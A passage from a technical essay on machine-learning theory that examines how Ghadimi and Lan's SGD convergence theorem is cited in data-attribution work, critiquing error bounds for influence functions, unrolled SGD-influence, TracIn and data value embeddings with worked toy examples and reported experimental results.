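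These departures from a power law make long extrapolations risky. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) fits a power law to runs of 255 to 502 billion tokens and uses it to recommend a learning rate of 0.000385 for 10 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as in the longest run fitted. Over that distance, changing the exponent by 0.1 would change the recommended rate by about 35 per cent. The scaling law in the Laguna report gives 0.00035 for Kimi K2, whose developers used 0.0002.

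Even an exponent of exactly 0.5 would be only weak evidence for Ghadimi and Lan's theorem, because the convex theory predicts the same scaling and explains the schedule's shape much better.

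## Estimating one training example's influence, and why the theorem is cited there

Ghadimi and Lan's theorem also appears in research on data attribution, which estimates how individual training examples affected a model. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) presents a method for finding harmful examples so that people can remove them and retrain the model. The method was meant to replace an older one that assumes a convex objective and a fully trained model. The paper cites the theorem to justify the learning rate in its error analysis.

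### The classical influence function

Since the 1970s, statisticians have had formulas for the effect of dropping one observation from a regression. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the general version to machine learning. Suppose that θ̂ minimises the mean loss f over n examples. Leaving out example z_j subtracts ℓ(z_j; θ)/n from f, where ℓ is the loss on one example, and the minimum moves by some δ. The gradient is zero at the new minimum. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at θ̂, a straight-line approximation to the gradient gives

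∇f(θ̂) + Hδ − ∇ℓ(z_j; θ̂)/n ≈ 0

The first term is zero because θ̂ is a minimum, so

δ ≈ H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_j; θ̂)/n

In the toy problem with data 1, 2 and 6, H = 1 and the gradient of the example 6 at θ = 3 is −3. The formula predicts that dropping the 6 moves the minimum by −1, but the true change is −1.5. The error is this large only because the dataset is tiny. With a hundred copies of each number, dropping one 6 moves the minimum by −0.01003, and the formula gives −0.01.

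The derivation needs a model trained to the optimum. If training stops early, ∇f(θ̂) is not zero, so θ̂ is not a minimum even before an example is removed. The derivation also needs positive curvature in every direction. At the top of the hump in the double well, H = −1, and the formula gives −∇ℓ(z_j; θ̂)/n. This is the shift in the top of the hump, but SGD would move downhill in the opposite direction.

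Koh and Liang therefore assume that f is twice differentiable and strictly convex. They tested logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the results of retraining. For neural networks, they replace the loss near the trained parameters with a convex quadratic and report that the results are still informative. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that approximations of this kind are not guaranteed to be correct when the objective is non-convex.

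According to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), earlier error analyses assume strong convexity over the whole parameter space, which often fails even when the objective is convex. For example, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−x)) is convex, but its curvature goes to zero as x grows.

### Leaving an example out of a training run

Hara and colleagues changed the question so that it no longer refers to a minimum. They compare the actual training run with a counterfactual run that starts from the same parameters and uses the same minibatches and learning rates, but skips example z_j wherever it comes up. If S_t is the minibatch at step t and b is its size, the counterfactual run follows

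θ′_{t+1} = θ′_t − (η_t/b) Σ ∇ℓ(z_i; θ′_t), summed over every i in S_t except j

The divisor b stays the same, so the other examples in the batch get no extra weight. The SGD-influence of z_j is the difference θ′ − θ between the two runs. It is defined at every step, whether or not training has converged. This suited Hara and colleagues because people often stop training when the validation error is lowest, and the training loss may not be at a minimum then.

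In the toy problem, suppose SGD starts at θ = 5 with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses the examples 6, 1 and 2 in that order. The parameter moves to 5.1, then 4.69, then 4.421. The counterfactual run skips the 6 and goes from 5 to 4.6 to 4.34. The SGD-influence of the 6 is therefore 4.34 − 4.421 = −0.081.

This is far from −1.5, but neither number is wrong, because one describes where three steps of SGD end up and the other describes the minimum. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distinction matters even for a convex model. They trained a regularised logistic regression on images of clothing and ranked the training examples by several kinds of influence. The ranking by the classical formula was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by the exact effect of one extra gradient step on each example.

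### The unrolled estimate

Computing SGD-influence exactly takes one extra training run per example. Hara and colleagues approximate it from the original run alone. Suppose first that each example appears once, and that z_j appears at step s. The two runs are identical up to then. At step s the original run subtracts the example's gradient and the counterfactual run does not, so immediately afterwards they differ by

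δ_{s+1} = (η_s/b)∇ℓ(z_j; θ_s)

From then on both runs use the same examples, but they compute the gradients at slightly different points. If H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on minibatch t, the two minibatch gradients differ by about H_tδ_t. Subtracting one update from the other gives

δ_{t+1} ≈ δ_t − η_tH_tδ_t = (I − η_tH_t)δ_t

Applying this at every remaining step gives the unrolled estimate:

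(I − η_TH_T)(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ... (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) (η_s/b)∇ℓ(z_j; θ_s)

The only approximation is to treat the change in the gradient as linear, which is exact for a quadratic. In the toy problem, the example 6 has gradient −1 at θ = 5, so skipping it shifts θ by −0.1. Each later example has curvature 1 and multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The estimate is −0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.081, which exactly equals the SGD-influence.

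Positive curvature shrinks the effect of an example because later steps pull both runs towards the same minimum, while negative curvature pushes the runs apart. If the two later losses had curvature −1, each factor would be 1.1 and the difference would grow to −0.121. Over 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, curvature 1 multiplies the difference by about 10⁻⁴⁴, and curvature −1 multiplies it by about 10⁴³.

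When training makes several passes over the data, Hara and colleagues compute this product for each appearance of z_j and add the results. The sum is no longer exact, even for quadratics. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, point out that when z_j reappears, the counterfactual run skips its curvature as well as its gradient, and the sum doesn't account for the skipped curvature. If the toy run uses the 6 a second time after the 2, the true influence is −0.2389 and the estimate is −0.2308. The sum is still the exact derivative of the final parameters with respect to the weight of z_j, apart from the sign, but it misses the nonlinear part of how the parameters change as that weight falls from one to zero.

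In most applications, people want to know a training example's effect on only a single number, such as the validation loss. Hara and colleagues can therefore avoid computing the full matrices H_t, which would be impractical because each has one entry for every pair of parameters. They start with the gradient u of that number at the end of training and work backwards, replacing u with u − η_tH_tu at each step. Computing the product H_tu takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and one backward pass through the training steps covers every training example. The main difficulty is storage, because the pass needs the parameters from every step. Twenty epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 64 produce about 15,600 copies of the model.

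### How the two kinds of influence are related

The classical formula reappears if training settles at a minimum. Take one direction with curvature h > 0, and suppose that full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η has already reached the minimum, where example z_j has gradient g. Leaving out z_j adds ηg/n to the difference at every step, and each later step multiplies it by 1 − ηh. If η is below 2/h, the total approaches

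(ηg/n)(1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + ...) = g/(nh)

which is H⁻¹∇ℓ/n in one dimension. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves a more general result, on the condition that the parameters converge to a local minimum.

That result requires the parameters to converge to a minimum, which Ghadimi and Lan's theorem does not guarantee.

### The convex error bound

Hara and colleagues prove two bounds on the gap between the unrolled estimate and the true SGD-influence. The first, their Theorem 5, assumes that the curvature of every example's loss lies between λ > 0 and Λ in every direction, and that no learning rate exceeds 1/Λ. Define

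h_j(a) = (η_s/b)‖∇ℓ(z_j; θ_s)‖ × (1 − η_{s+1}a)(1 − η_{s+2}a) ... (1 − η_Ta)

This is the length that the initial difference would have at the end of training if the curvature were always a. The error of the estimate is then at most

√(2(h_j(λ)² + h_j(Λ)²))

This error bound is larger than the influence can be. Hara and colleagues show in the same proof that the true SGD-influence has length at most h_j(λ), whereas their error bound is at least √2 times h_j(λ). Guessing zero influence for every example would therefore have a better guarantee. In the three-step toy run, the influence has size 0.081 and the estimate is exact, but with λ = Λ = 1 the theorem's error bound is 0.162.

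The proof also has a gap, because it relies on a lower bound for the inner product of the true and estimated influence, while the preceding lemma bounds only their lengths. Those length bounds and the triangle inequality give an error bound of 2h_j(λ). With either bound, the error goes to zero if training continues long enough after step s, but the influence also goes to zero.

### The non-convex error bound

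Theorem 6 drops the convexity assumption. It assumes that every example's gradient has norm at most G and that second derivatives change by at most M per unit of distance. As written, it also bounds the curvature by Λ, but only from above. The proof needs a bound on negative curvature too, which Shi and colleagues include when they restate the assumptions.

For the learning rate, Hara and colleagues take η = O(c/√T), and remark that SGD with this rate is "theoretically justified to converge to a stationary point", citing Ghadimi and Lan. The error of the unrolled estimate is then at most

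exp(O(cΛ√T)) · c²TG²M/Λ

The proof, in their appendix, is short. At each step the straight-line approximation adds an error of at most ηM‖δ_t‖². Neither run can move further than ηG in one step, so the two can never be more than 2ηGT apart. Every later step multiplies an existing error by at most 1 + ηΛ. Adding up the errors from all the steps gives

4((1 + ηΛ)^(T−1) − 1) · η²T²G²M/Λ

This holds for any constant learning rate. Hara and colleagues substitute c/√T for η only in the last line of the proof. The proof does not require the gradient to become small or the run to approach a stationary point.

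### What the citation supports

Hara and colleagues introduce Theorem 6 as an indication that their estimate "can approximate SGD-influence well". Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. With a learning rate of c/√T, SGD reaches points where the gradient is small.
2. A learning rate at which training works is a fair one to study.
3. With this learning rate, the unrolled estimate is accurate.

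Ghadimi and Lan proved the statement about gradients, if it refers to the average over the run. Their theorem is therefore a good reason to study the rate. An error bound that held only at learning rates too low to train a model would be of little interest, and citing the theorem addresses that concern.

The citation does not support the claim of accuracy. Ghadimi and Lan bound first derivatives, but the factors I − η_tH_t depend on second derivatives, and curvature can have either sign where the gradient is small. Relying on convergence would also be odd here, since Hara and colleagues designed SGD-influence for models that have not converged.

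Theorem 6 is therefore the only support for accuracy, and its bound grows with T. In the running example, where D = σ = 1, the recommended rate is 1/√T, so c = 1. Setting Λ = 10, the same as L, is a favourable choice, because Λ must hold for every example's loss and L only for their mean. At T = 10,000 the exponent cΛ√T is 1,000, and e^1000 is about 10^434. The unsimplified product in the proof is 1.1^9,999, or about 10^414. For a million steps, cΛ√T is 10,000.

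The same learning rates that help the convergence theorem hurt the influence bound. For any schedule, the later factors multiply an error by at most e^(ΛS), where S is the sum of the learning rates. Ghadimi and Lan's bound has 2S − LQ in the denominator, so it needs S to be large. This table shows both quantities in the running example after 10,000 steps at various constant rates:

| Learning rate | S | Bound on E‖∇f(θ_R)‖² | Exponent ΛS |
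|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.105 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.51 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 50 | 1 |

The squared gradient norm at the starting point is at most 100, so the convergence theorem guarantees very little progress at the only rate in the table that keeps the exponential factor small. An exponent of 1 corresponds to the same total movement as a single gradient step with learning rate 1/Λ.

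The notation O(c/√T) obscures this conflict because it also includes much smaller rates, such as c/T. At c/T, S equals c however long the run, so the influence bound stops growing, but Ghadimi and Lan's bound also stops shrinking.

The two analyses also differ, less seriously, in how they treat the data. Ghadimi and Lan need each gradient estimate to be unbiased given the earlier steps, while Hara and colleagues derive their influence estimate for a single pass that uses each example once. If the examples are drawn independently from some population, the convergence theorem still applies to such a pass, but to the expected loss on new data rather than the training loss.

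### Why the worst case need not be typical

The exponential growth can occur, for example, on the double well ¼(θ² − 1)². Suppose that every gradient after step s comes from this function and the learning rate is 0.1. The original run is at θ = 0, the top of the hump, and skipping z_j would have put it at 0.001. The curvature at the top is −1, so the unrolled estimate grows by 10 per cent a step, reaching 13.8 after 100 steps and about 190,000 after 200. The counterfactual run rolls down to the minimum at 1 and stays there, so the true influence never exceeds 1. The gradient along the original run is exactly zero, which is the best outcome that Ghadimi and Lan's theorem could describe.

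This example works only if the run stays on the hump. With any noise, SGD would soon roll off to one side and reach a region of positive curvature, where differences between the two runs shrink again. At a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand steps with curvature −1 amplify a difference about 21,000 times, but a thousand steps with curvature 1 then shrink it to 90 per cent of its original size. The difference would reach the bound in Theorem 6 only if the curvature were close to −Λ at almost every step, and always along the direction in which the two runs differ.

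The estimated difference can also grow when curvature is large and positive. If the curvature h exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηh is below −1, so the difference changes sign and grows at each step. Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training often hovers around this threshold, where the factors in the sharpest directions barely shrink the difference. Theorem 5 avoids this case by requiring η ≤ 1/Λ.

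Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, prove another exponential bound for essentially the same estimate and stress that it describes the worst case. Their measured errors were sometimes close to zero. Still, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that errors grow with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining, as the bound implies.

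### How accurate the estimates were

Hara and colleagues tested their estimate on problems small enough to compute the true SGD-influence of every example. They drew 200 training examples from each of three datasets: census records from Adult, posts about two kinds of computer hardware from 20Newsgroups, and ones and sevens from MNIST. They trained a logistic regression, which is convex, and a neural network with two layers of eight units. For each training example, they estimated how leaving it out would change the validation loss.

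They scored the estimates in two ways. Kendall's tau compares the estimated and true rankings of all 200 examples, and equals 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The Jaccard index measures how well the method finds the 20 most influential examples, ten with positive and ten with negative influence. It is the number of examples that the true and estimated sets share, divided by the number in either. The table gives averages over 100 random subsets, with Koh and Liang's method for comparison:

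| Model and data | Tau, unrolled | Tau, classical | Jaccard, unrolled | Jaccard, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression, 20Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Neural network, 20Newsgroups | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
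| Neural network, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The unrolled estimates are very good for logistic regression, far better than Theorem 5 guarantees. They are useful but much less reliable for the neural networks. A tau of 0.45 means the estimate puts about 72 per cent of pairs in the right order, against 50 per cent for guessing. A Jaccard index of 0.25 corresponds to finding about 8 of the 20 most influential examples.

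The comparison with the classical method is harder to interpret because the true values in this test are SGD-influences, while Koh and Liang's formula estimates how a minimum moves. Li and colleagues argue that an influence method should be compared only against a reference for the quantity it estimates. This mismatch presumably explains some of the classical method's poorer results. For the neural networks, Hara and colleagues also had to add 1 to the diagonal of H to deal with negative eigenvalues, which changes the estimate further.

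These experiments do not test the 1/√T rate. The logistic regressions used 0.1/√t or 0.01/√t, which falls during training and does not depend on the planned number of steps. The neural networks used a constant 0.1 for 100 steps. This equals 1/√T, but any constant rate equals c/√T for some c, so testing the scaling would require runs of different lengths. Both theorems also require twice-differentiable losses, which the networks did not have because they used rectified linear units.

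### Removing harmful examples

The larger experiments tested whether the estimates could improve a model. Hara and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for 20 passes over the training data, with a constant learning rate of 0.05. They estimated how leaving out each training image would change the loss on 10,000 held-out images, removed the most harmful ones and retrained. Over 30 random splits of the data, removing 10 to 100 images reduced test error by a statistically significant amount on both datasets. When they removed 100, the error fell in 25 of 30 trials on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10.

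Their method also did better than Koh and Liang's. Removing images at random, or those flagged by two outlier detectors, gave no significant improvement. One detector tended to flag images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, whereas the influence estimates picked out images with confusing shapes.

On MNIST, S was about 780, so with Λ = 10 the exponent in the error bound would be about 7,800. The estimates were still clearly informative. However, informative estimates are easier to get than accurate ones, because a ranking can be poor overall and still put some harmful images near the top.

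The main retraining test was also fairly undemanding, since it used the full dataset for 19 passes, then left out the chosen images in one final pass. A version of the method that retraced only that final pass worked about as well as the full one. It needs about a twentieth of the storage and multiplies far fewer factors together, so errors have fewer steps in which to grow. Its success suggests that this application did not need accurate tracing over the whole run, which is the subject of Theorem 6.

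### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a simpler method called TracIn, which leaves out the later steps altogether. It adds up how much the loss on a test example z′ fell at the steps that used the training example z. With one example per step, the estimate is

Σ η_t ∇ℓ(z′; θ_t)·∇ℓ(z; θ_t), summed over the steps that used z

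Like the unrolled estimate, TracIn relies on a straight-line approximation. Pruthi and colleagues justify it by saying that step sizes are "typically quite small", but don't specify how step sizes should depend on T. They checked the approximation by comparing predicted and actual changes in the loss at individual steps of an MNIST run, and found a correlation of 0.978.

Unlike TracIn, the unrolled method accounts for the steps that come after the one using the training example. In the earlier toy run through 6, 1 and 2, with 2 as the test example, the step that uses the 6 raises the test loss by 0.305, and TracIn's estimate is 0.3. But the later steps reverse part of that increase, so leaving out the 6 lowers the final test loss by only 0.193. The unrolled method's estimate is 0.196.

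Because TracIn has no product of factors, its errors cannot compound. If every example's loss has gradient norm at most G and curvature at most Λ in absolute value, the error at step t is at most ΛG²η_t²/2. The total error is then at most ΛG²Q/2, which equals ΛG²c²/2 for η = c/√T, regardless of the number of steps. For Λ = 10 and c = G = 1, the total error is at most 5, while the terms themselves can add up to 100 over 10,000 steps. The 1/√T rate therefore controls TracIn's approximation error, although this argument does not use convergence either.

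That guarantee covers only the changes in loss at the steps that used z. Pruthi and colleagues consider these changes a better measure of influence than the effect of leaving an example out. They argue that if a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one may have no effect even though the pair matters a great deal.

In practice, TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step. Pruthi and colleagues tested this version on CIFAR-10 after giving a tenth of the training images wrong labels. They ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. This influence tends to be high for mislabelled images. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Weighting the checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate gave similar results.

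Ignoring the later steps can lead to poor predictions of what would happen without an example. Shi and colleagues compared TracIn with retraining on MNIST, at a constant learning rate of 0.1. After 4 passes over the data, TracIn's Kendall's tau was 0.82, slightly better than the 0.78 of DVEmb, an efficient version of the unrolled estimate. After 32 passes, DVEmb still scored 0.67, but TracIn had fallen to −0.15.

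## Later error bounds and experiments on influence estimates

Hara and colleagues' bound on the error of the unrolled estimate grows exponentially with √T when the loss is non-convex. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) prove a bound that doesn't grow with T, but their proof relies on learning rates so low that Ghadimi and Lan's theorem no longer guarantees a small gradient.

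### Data value embedding

Wang and colleagues apply the unrolled estimate to leaving an example out of a single training step. They call the estimated change in the final parameters the example's data value embedding. They predict the resulting change in a test example's loss by taking the dot product of the embedding with the test example's gradient at the end of training. The embeddings don't depend on the test example, so one can compute them once and reuse them for any test example.

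To avoid second derivatives, Wang and colleagues replace the curvature matrix H_t with the sum of gg^T over the examples in the batch, where g is an example's gradient. The embedding of an example with gradient g at step s is then

η_s g − η_s Σ (g′·g) × (embedding of the later example)

where the sum runs over all later examples and g′ is the gradient of each. If a later example has a similar gradient, it takes over part of the earlier one's influence. Working backwards from the last step gives every embedding in one pass. With compressed gradients, this processed 668 examples a second for Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, against 42 for a fast implementation of the classical influence function.

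Replacing the curvature with the squared gradient can be inaccurate for single examples. Take a logistic regression with one parameter and input 1, and let p be the probability it gives to the correct label. The true curvature is p(1 − p) and the squared gradient is (1 − p)². The curvature is 0.09 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, but the squared gradient is 0.01 at p = 0.9, which is nine times too small, and 0.81 at p = 0.1, which is nine times too large. The errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities are correct.

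A sum of terms gg^T never has negative curvature, so later steps can only shrink an embedding unless the learning rate is very high. This removes the exponential growth from the estimate, but the true influence can still grow. The error bound below uses exact second derivatives, so it doesn't cover the embeddings that people compute in practice.

One of the paper's main findings is that, in the Pythia run, estimated influence per unit of learning rate was very high for a short time at the start, then low for a long stretch, then rose towards the end. One would expect the late rise from a method in which later steps can only shrink earlier influence. But an experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the pattern some independent support. They selected training data by how well its gradients matched those of a validation batch, and doing so only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked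 almost as well as doing so throughout.

### An error bound that does not grow with T

The bound requires the learning rate to be

η_t = C/√(Tt)

for some constant C. This combines the two schedules that earlier sections treated as alternatives, since it has a scale of 1/√T and also decays as 1/√t within the run. Wang and colleagues call the decay a common choice and cite the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. That paper's schedule does decay as 1/√t, but its peak doesn't depend on T.

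They keep Hara and colleagues' two limits, G on the size of each example's gradient and M on how fast second derivatives change, and also assume that the curvature at step t is at most Λ/√t. The proof has four steps. For simplicity, suppose each batch contains one example.

1. As in Hara and colleagues' proof, treating the gradient as linear adds an error of at most η_tM‖δ_t‖² at step t, where δ_t is the true difference between the two runs.
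2. Later steps can amplify this error. Since the curvature is at most Λ/√t, step t multiplies it by at most 1 + CΛ/(t√T). Over the whole run these factors multiply to at most e^(CΛ ln T/√T), which is never more than e^(CΛ).
3. The two runs can move apart by at most 2η_tG per step, so ‖δ_t‖ is at most 4GC√(t/T). The error added at step t is therefore at most 16G²C³M√t/T^(3/2).
4. The sum of √t over the run is at most (2/3)T^(3/2), which cancels the power of T.

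The total error is at most

(32/3)G²C³M e^(CΛ)

The theorem's statement omits the curvature assumption used in the second step of the proof, so Λ appears in the conclusion undefined. As in Hara and colleagues' theorem, the assumption bounds curvature only from above, but the proof also needs a bound on negative curvature.

With C = G = M = 1 and Λ = 10, the bound is about 235,000 for any number of steps. This is still very large, but in Hara and colleagues' theorem the amplification factor alone was about 10^414 after 10,000 steps.

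The assumption of falling curvature is doubtful. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss becomes flatter near minima, but they cite no measurements. In measurements by Cohen and colleagues and by Kalra and colleagues, curvature often rose during training.

However, the bound would be independent of T even without this assumption, because the schedule keeps the sum of the learning rates, S, below 2C. If the curvature stays at Λ, the factors in the second step multiply to at most e^(ΛS), so the only change is that e^(2CΛ) replaces e^(CΛ).

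### The conflict with convergence

The same limit on S breaks Ghadimi and Lan's guarantee, just as it did at a rate of c/T. Their bound on E‖∇f(θ_R)‖²/L is never less than D²/(2S). With S below 2C, it never falls below D²/(4C), however long the run. The table compares the two schedules in the running example, where L = 10 and D = σ = 1, with C = 1:

| Steps T | S at η = 1/√T | Bound on E‖∇f(θ_R)‖² | S at η_t = 1/√(Tt) | Bound on E‖∇f(θ_R)‖² |
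|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.86 | 3.29 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.105 | 1.99 | 2.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

A bounded S limits SGD itself, not just the upper bound. With bounded gradients, the parameters can travel only a limited distance, here less than 2CG, so every point with a small gradient may be out of reach.

As T grows, Q also goes to zero, so the noise averages out and SGD approaches a smooth downhill path that stops after a fixed time. Extra steps only divide this path more finely. In the toy problem with data 1, 2 and 6, a long run from θ = 5 with C = 1 ends near 3.27 instead of reaching the minimum at 3.

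### Comparing the error with the influence

The error bound is not much use in long runs, because it stays constant while the influence goes to zero. Leaving an example out of step s initially changes the parameters by at most η_sG = CG/√(Ts), and later steps multiply this change by at most a constant, so the influence shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. In a long enough run, estimating every influence as zero would have a smaller error bound, as was also true for Hara and colleagues' convex theorem.

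A tighter proof fixes this. The third step above allows the two runs to drift apart from the very first step, as if they had nothing in common. In fact they are identical up to step s, and afterwards they use the same examples. Let K = e^(ΛS), which is the most by which later steps can amplify a difference. Then the runs are never more than Kη_sG apart, and adding up the errors from treating the gradient as linear gives a total of at most

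(M/2)K²G²η_s²S

Under Wang and colleagues' schedule, the bound on the unrolled estimate's error falls as 1/T. The influence of an example with a nonzero gradient falls only as 1/√T, because later steps can shrink it by at most a constant factor. The relative error therefore goes to zero as T grows, so the unrolled estimate becomes accurate in long runs.

The tighter proof doesn't remove the conflict, because K still grows exponentially with S. At Ghadimi and Lan's constant rate of c/√T, K is e^(cΛ√T).

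One schedule can in principle satisfy both guarantees. If the learning rate is constant and S = (ln T)/(4Λ), then K is only T^(1/4), and the relative error of the influence estimate goes to zero. Ghadimi and Lan's bound also goes to zero, because S grows without limit, but it shrinks extremely slowly. In the running example with Λ = 10, the bound is about 200/ln T, so getting it below 0.01 would take around 10^8,686 steps.

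Wang and colleagues could have made more use of their curvature assumption. Amplification at low learning rates comes only from negative curvature. Suppose negative curvature fades as Λ/√t, whether or not positive curvature fades. At the ordinary constant rate c/√T, K is then at most e^(2cΛ), even though S grows as √T. The error of the unrolled estimate falls as 1/√T, as does Ghadimi and Lan's bound. The extra decay in the learning rate would therefore be unnecessary if SGD reliably moved into regions without much negative curvature. Ghadimi and Lan's theorem doesn't show that it does, because it bounds only the gradient.

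### The same trade-off in algorithmic stability

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) had already encountered this trade-off in *Train faster, generalize better*, which is about how well a trained model performs on new data. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most a small amount. That amount also bounds the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data.

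For convex losses with gradients of norm at most G, they show that the amount is at most 2G²S/n, where n is the number of training examples. Only steps that use the replaced example can push the two runs further apart. The bound still grows with S, but only in proportion.

For non-convex losses, the other steps can push the runs apart by a factor of up to 1 + η_tΛ, as in the influence bounds. Hardt, Recht and Singer limit the damage by requiring η_t ≤ c/t, so that S grows only like log T. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, their bound is then roughly proportional to

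T^(cΛ/(1 + cΛ))/n

With Λ = 10, c = 0.1, G = 1 and 50,000 training examples, the full bound after a million steps is about 0.018, which is a useful guarantee. But S is only 1.44, and in the running example Ghadimi and Lan's bound on the expected squared gradient norm is still 3.7.

An influence estimate can be accurate even when the difference between the two runs is large, whereas stability requires it to be small. The worst-case proofs are still similar, because a linear approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only while the runs stay close together.

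Xu and Wu analyze their Dynamic Influence Tracker differently. The tracker applies the unrolled estimate to any chosen window of training. They assume that gradients and second derivatives are bounded and change at a limited rate, that leaving an example out of a minibatch changes the average curvature only slightly, and that the two runs stay within a fixed distance of each other.

That last assumption already bounds the influence, which is most of what one would want to prove. Even so, their error bound contains an exponential whose exponent is Λη_max times the number of steps, where η_max is the highest learning rate. Using the highest rate for every step, instead of the sum of the actual rates, makes the bound very loose for decaying schedules. For Wang and colleagues' schedule with C = 1 and Λ = 10, the exponent after 10,000 steps is about 1,000, whereas ΛS is less than 20.

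### When convergence does help

Unlike the bounds so far, the main theorem of *Distributional Training Data Attribution* depends on convergence. The paper treats a trained model as a random draw from the distribution of models that training might produce, and studies how removing an example would change that distribution. The theorem shows that if SGD converges to suitable minima, the unrolled estimate approaches the classical influence function.

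Let r_t be the derivative of the parameters at step t as one example's weight is reduced. Divided by the number of examples, it gives the unrolled estimate. With small learning rates, θ and r approximately follow two differential equations:

dθ/dt = −∇f(θ)

dr/dt = −∇²f(θ)r + ∇ℓ(θ)

where ℓ is the loss on the example in question. Near a minimum, r settles at the influence function whatever its earlier value, for the same reason as in the one-dimensional calculation in the previous section. At a saddle, the curvature is negative in some direction and r grows exponentially instead.

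A long run therefore helps here, because positive curvature near the minimum gradually erases the effects of what happened earlier. It is a problem in the worst-case bounds because they allow for negative curvature at every step.

The theorem has a long list of assumptions:

- The second derivatives of f and the example's gradient are bounded and change at a limited rate.
- The learning rates meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, so that S grows without limit while Q stays finite.
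- θ_t and r_t both stay bounded throughout training.
- SGD converges to stationary points with no downward curvature.
- At those points, the example's gradient has no component along directions in which f is flat.
- The nonzero curvatures at those points stay above some positive number.
- Noiseless gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, started nearby, converges quickly and uniformly to such points.

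These assumptions are much weaker than strong convexity, which influence functions usually require, but they are still restrictive. Assuming a bound on r_t rules out unlimited growth of the estimate from the start, although it allows any amount of temporary growth. If a classifier can fit its training data perfectly, cross-entropy loss may keep falling as the weights grow, and then θ_t doesn't stay bounded.

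In the earlier model with loss (1 − uv)², the minima form the curve uv = 1. Across the curve, r_t converges to the influence function. The loss is flat along the curve, so the effects of earlier steps don't decay there, and r_t keeps a component that depends on the whole run and that the influence function omits. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, this component is always zero.

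This theorem establishes convergence of the older, asymptotic kind, so it gives no rate or error bound at a finite T. It also compares two estimates with each other, not with the result of retraining. If removing an example would send SGD into a different minimum, the estimates could agree and both be wrong.

An experiment on predicting the strength of concrete supports the theorem. Late in training, the changes predicted by unrolling and by influence functions had a correlation of about 0.9, and they agreed more closely at lower learning rates. The gradient of the model's output was very small in the flat directions, so the component that influence functions leave out hardly mattered.

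The paper also offers a reason why influence functions often do poorly when researchers test them by removing one example and retraining. New random choices during retraining can change the model far more than removing the example does. Researchers must then retrain many models to see the example's effect, so a low correlation between the estimated and measured effects doesn't prove that the estimates are bad.

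### Accuracy at different learning rates

Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying the same minibatches. In their smallest experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 units on 4,992 MNIST images for one pass, in batches of 64. For each of 200 randomly chosen images, they left the image out of its training step, replayed the rest of the run and measured the change in loss on 500 validation images. They compared these true effects with the estimates using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, on the same scale as Kendall's tau.

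They trained the network with AdamW, but their baseline, Wang and colleagues' efficient version of the unrolled estimate, assumes SGD training. They also derived a second estimate that accounts for AdamW's updates and, as a check, trained the network with SGD.

| Learning rate | AdamW training, SGD-based estimate | AdamW training, AdamW-based estimate | SGD training, SGD-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
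| 10⁻² | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.349 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.707 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.242 | 0.294 | 0.939 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.968 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.833 | 0.948 | 0.969 |

In every column, accuracy falls as the learning rate rises. The drop is especially large under AdamW, where even the matching estimate is close to useless at a learning rate of 10⁻² after only 78 steps.

The high correlations at the bottom of the table are less encouraging than they look, because the network probably learned little in those runs. An AdamW step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ the whole run moves a weight by less than about 0.001. Convergence and influence accuracy therefore conflict in practice, since the estimates are most reliable when training changes the network least.

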